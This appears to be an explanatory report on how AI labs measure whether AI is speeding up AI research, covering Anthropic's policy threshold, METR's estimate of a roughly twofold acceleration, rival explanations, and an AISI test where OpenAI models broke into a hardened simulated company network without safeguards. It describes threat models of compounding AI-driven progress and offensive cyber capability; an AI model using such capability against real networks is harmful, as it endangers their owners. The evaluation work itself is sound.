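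A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists weaknesses in the measurement. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was among the least certain. The size of its lead varied across reasonable selections of benchmarks, and few tests and models linked Anthropic's internal results to the public ones. The slope also reflects the work that went into building the model, whereas the safety question is how much the finished model will speed up work on its successors.

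### A threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic's former fourfold rule limited the gap between two models. Its current policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress, and comparing two versions cannot show whether a developer has crossed it.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration", which has two main conditions, would also meet the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

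Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the baseline rate and less than four months at the doubled rate.

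Anthropic's policy requires the new pace to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help. The fastest rate must cover at least three model generations, so one exceptional release can't set it. The policy sets no minimum number of generations for the new pace, and because it includes the words "or expect", Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any measurement confirms it.

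### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

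Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimates were:

| Measure | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
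| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The first interval excludes an unchanged pace, so the acceleration is statistically significant in this analysis. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the pace has more than doubled. The range of estimates across other choices of analysis is even wider, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow it, because analysts would still have to choose which models and benchmarks to include.

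METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some respondents put the acceleration as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight.

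Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, which makes further gains harder to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from later in November, likewise warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Training aimed too closely at the benchmarks would instead exaggerate the acceleration.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

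A dispute about Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference near a threshold. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which no measurement of this kind can distinguish from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

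In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

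Anthropic's wording is defensible because a doubling takes a long time to confirm. A developer that waited until the whole uncertainty interval for the speedup was above two might learn of the acceleration many months after it began, and there would be twice the usual progress during those months.

### A jump, a late arrival or a feedback loop

Several explanations can fit the same points on a graph. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that one large jump, at the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, fits quite well if the trend afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had already argued that a jump alone does not fit. A one-off cause, such as an unusually large training run, can produce a jump that may not recur in later models.

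The graph also gives some idea of the noise. In two cases an unreleased model has the same date as a public one, and dprkay takes these to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year.

The timing poses a more serious challenge to METR's explanation. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement of the industry's best models had already doubled in 2024. That speed-up came entirely from OpenAI, which had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, rather than the industry as a whole speeding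 up twice. Anthropic may just have benefited from the same training method later.

This would help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers, since the earlier period then contains OpenAI's faster growth. METR suggests that the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

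If progress sped up because a training method arrived late, it should continue along a steeper but straight line. If it sped up because AI is accelerating the research that produces better AI, the line should keep getting steeper. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A straight line and a gentle curve are hard to tell apart with a year of data, so evaluators have to rely heavily on evidence about the research itself, such as METR's interviews.

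Anthropic's threshold partly avoids the dispute because it requires only that AI plausibly played a role in the doubling. But the policy's definition does not specify whether the baseline is Anthropic's own record or the industry's. The company's pace has roughly doubled compared with its own earlier models, but on nostalgebraist's account it is only somewhat faster than OpenAI's pace after 2024.

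### What one very hard task can show

Sometimes the evidence for a jump is a single task. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. But it had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a set-up error gave them extra starting access, so the comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same advantages.

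Repeated runs can rule out luck in the models' answers. If an old version failed all five runs of a task and a new version succeeded in all five, equally capable versions would split the five successes this way only once in 252 cases. But these ten runs cover only one task, so they don't show how the models would do on a network with different software and weaknesses, and an analyst can't use them to estimate how much results vary from task to task.

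A single success on an important open problem is convincing, but Wang points out that if the chance of success was close to zero beforehand, evaluators should expect a failure, which is hardly informative. If a model has a 1% chance of success, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure 0.01, for an average of 0.08 bits. A task that the model has an even chance of solving provides a full bit. Wang also argues that if a test regularly produces successes, its problems are not that special, and the test has to meet the ordinary statistical standards.

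A task like this can help settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one real success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. The institute considered that its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The result is much weaker evidence about the size of the gain, and weaker still about whether progress is accelerating.

Long tasks can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps are independent:

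| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that recorded only completed attacks would see a model go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, even though the model's skill at each step had risen by less than a quarter.

Wang suggests getting more information out of each hard problem. An interviewer who sets one difficult exercise learns a lot from how the candidate solves it and whether the answer seems memorized, whereas most AI tests reduce hours of work to a pass or a fail. For a network attack, evaluators can record which steps each version completed, how much help it needed and where its predecessor got stuck. These partial results can show progress before any version completes the attack. But the steps all belong to one network, so an analyst must treat them as a group rather than as independent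 items.
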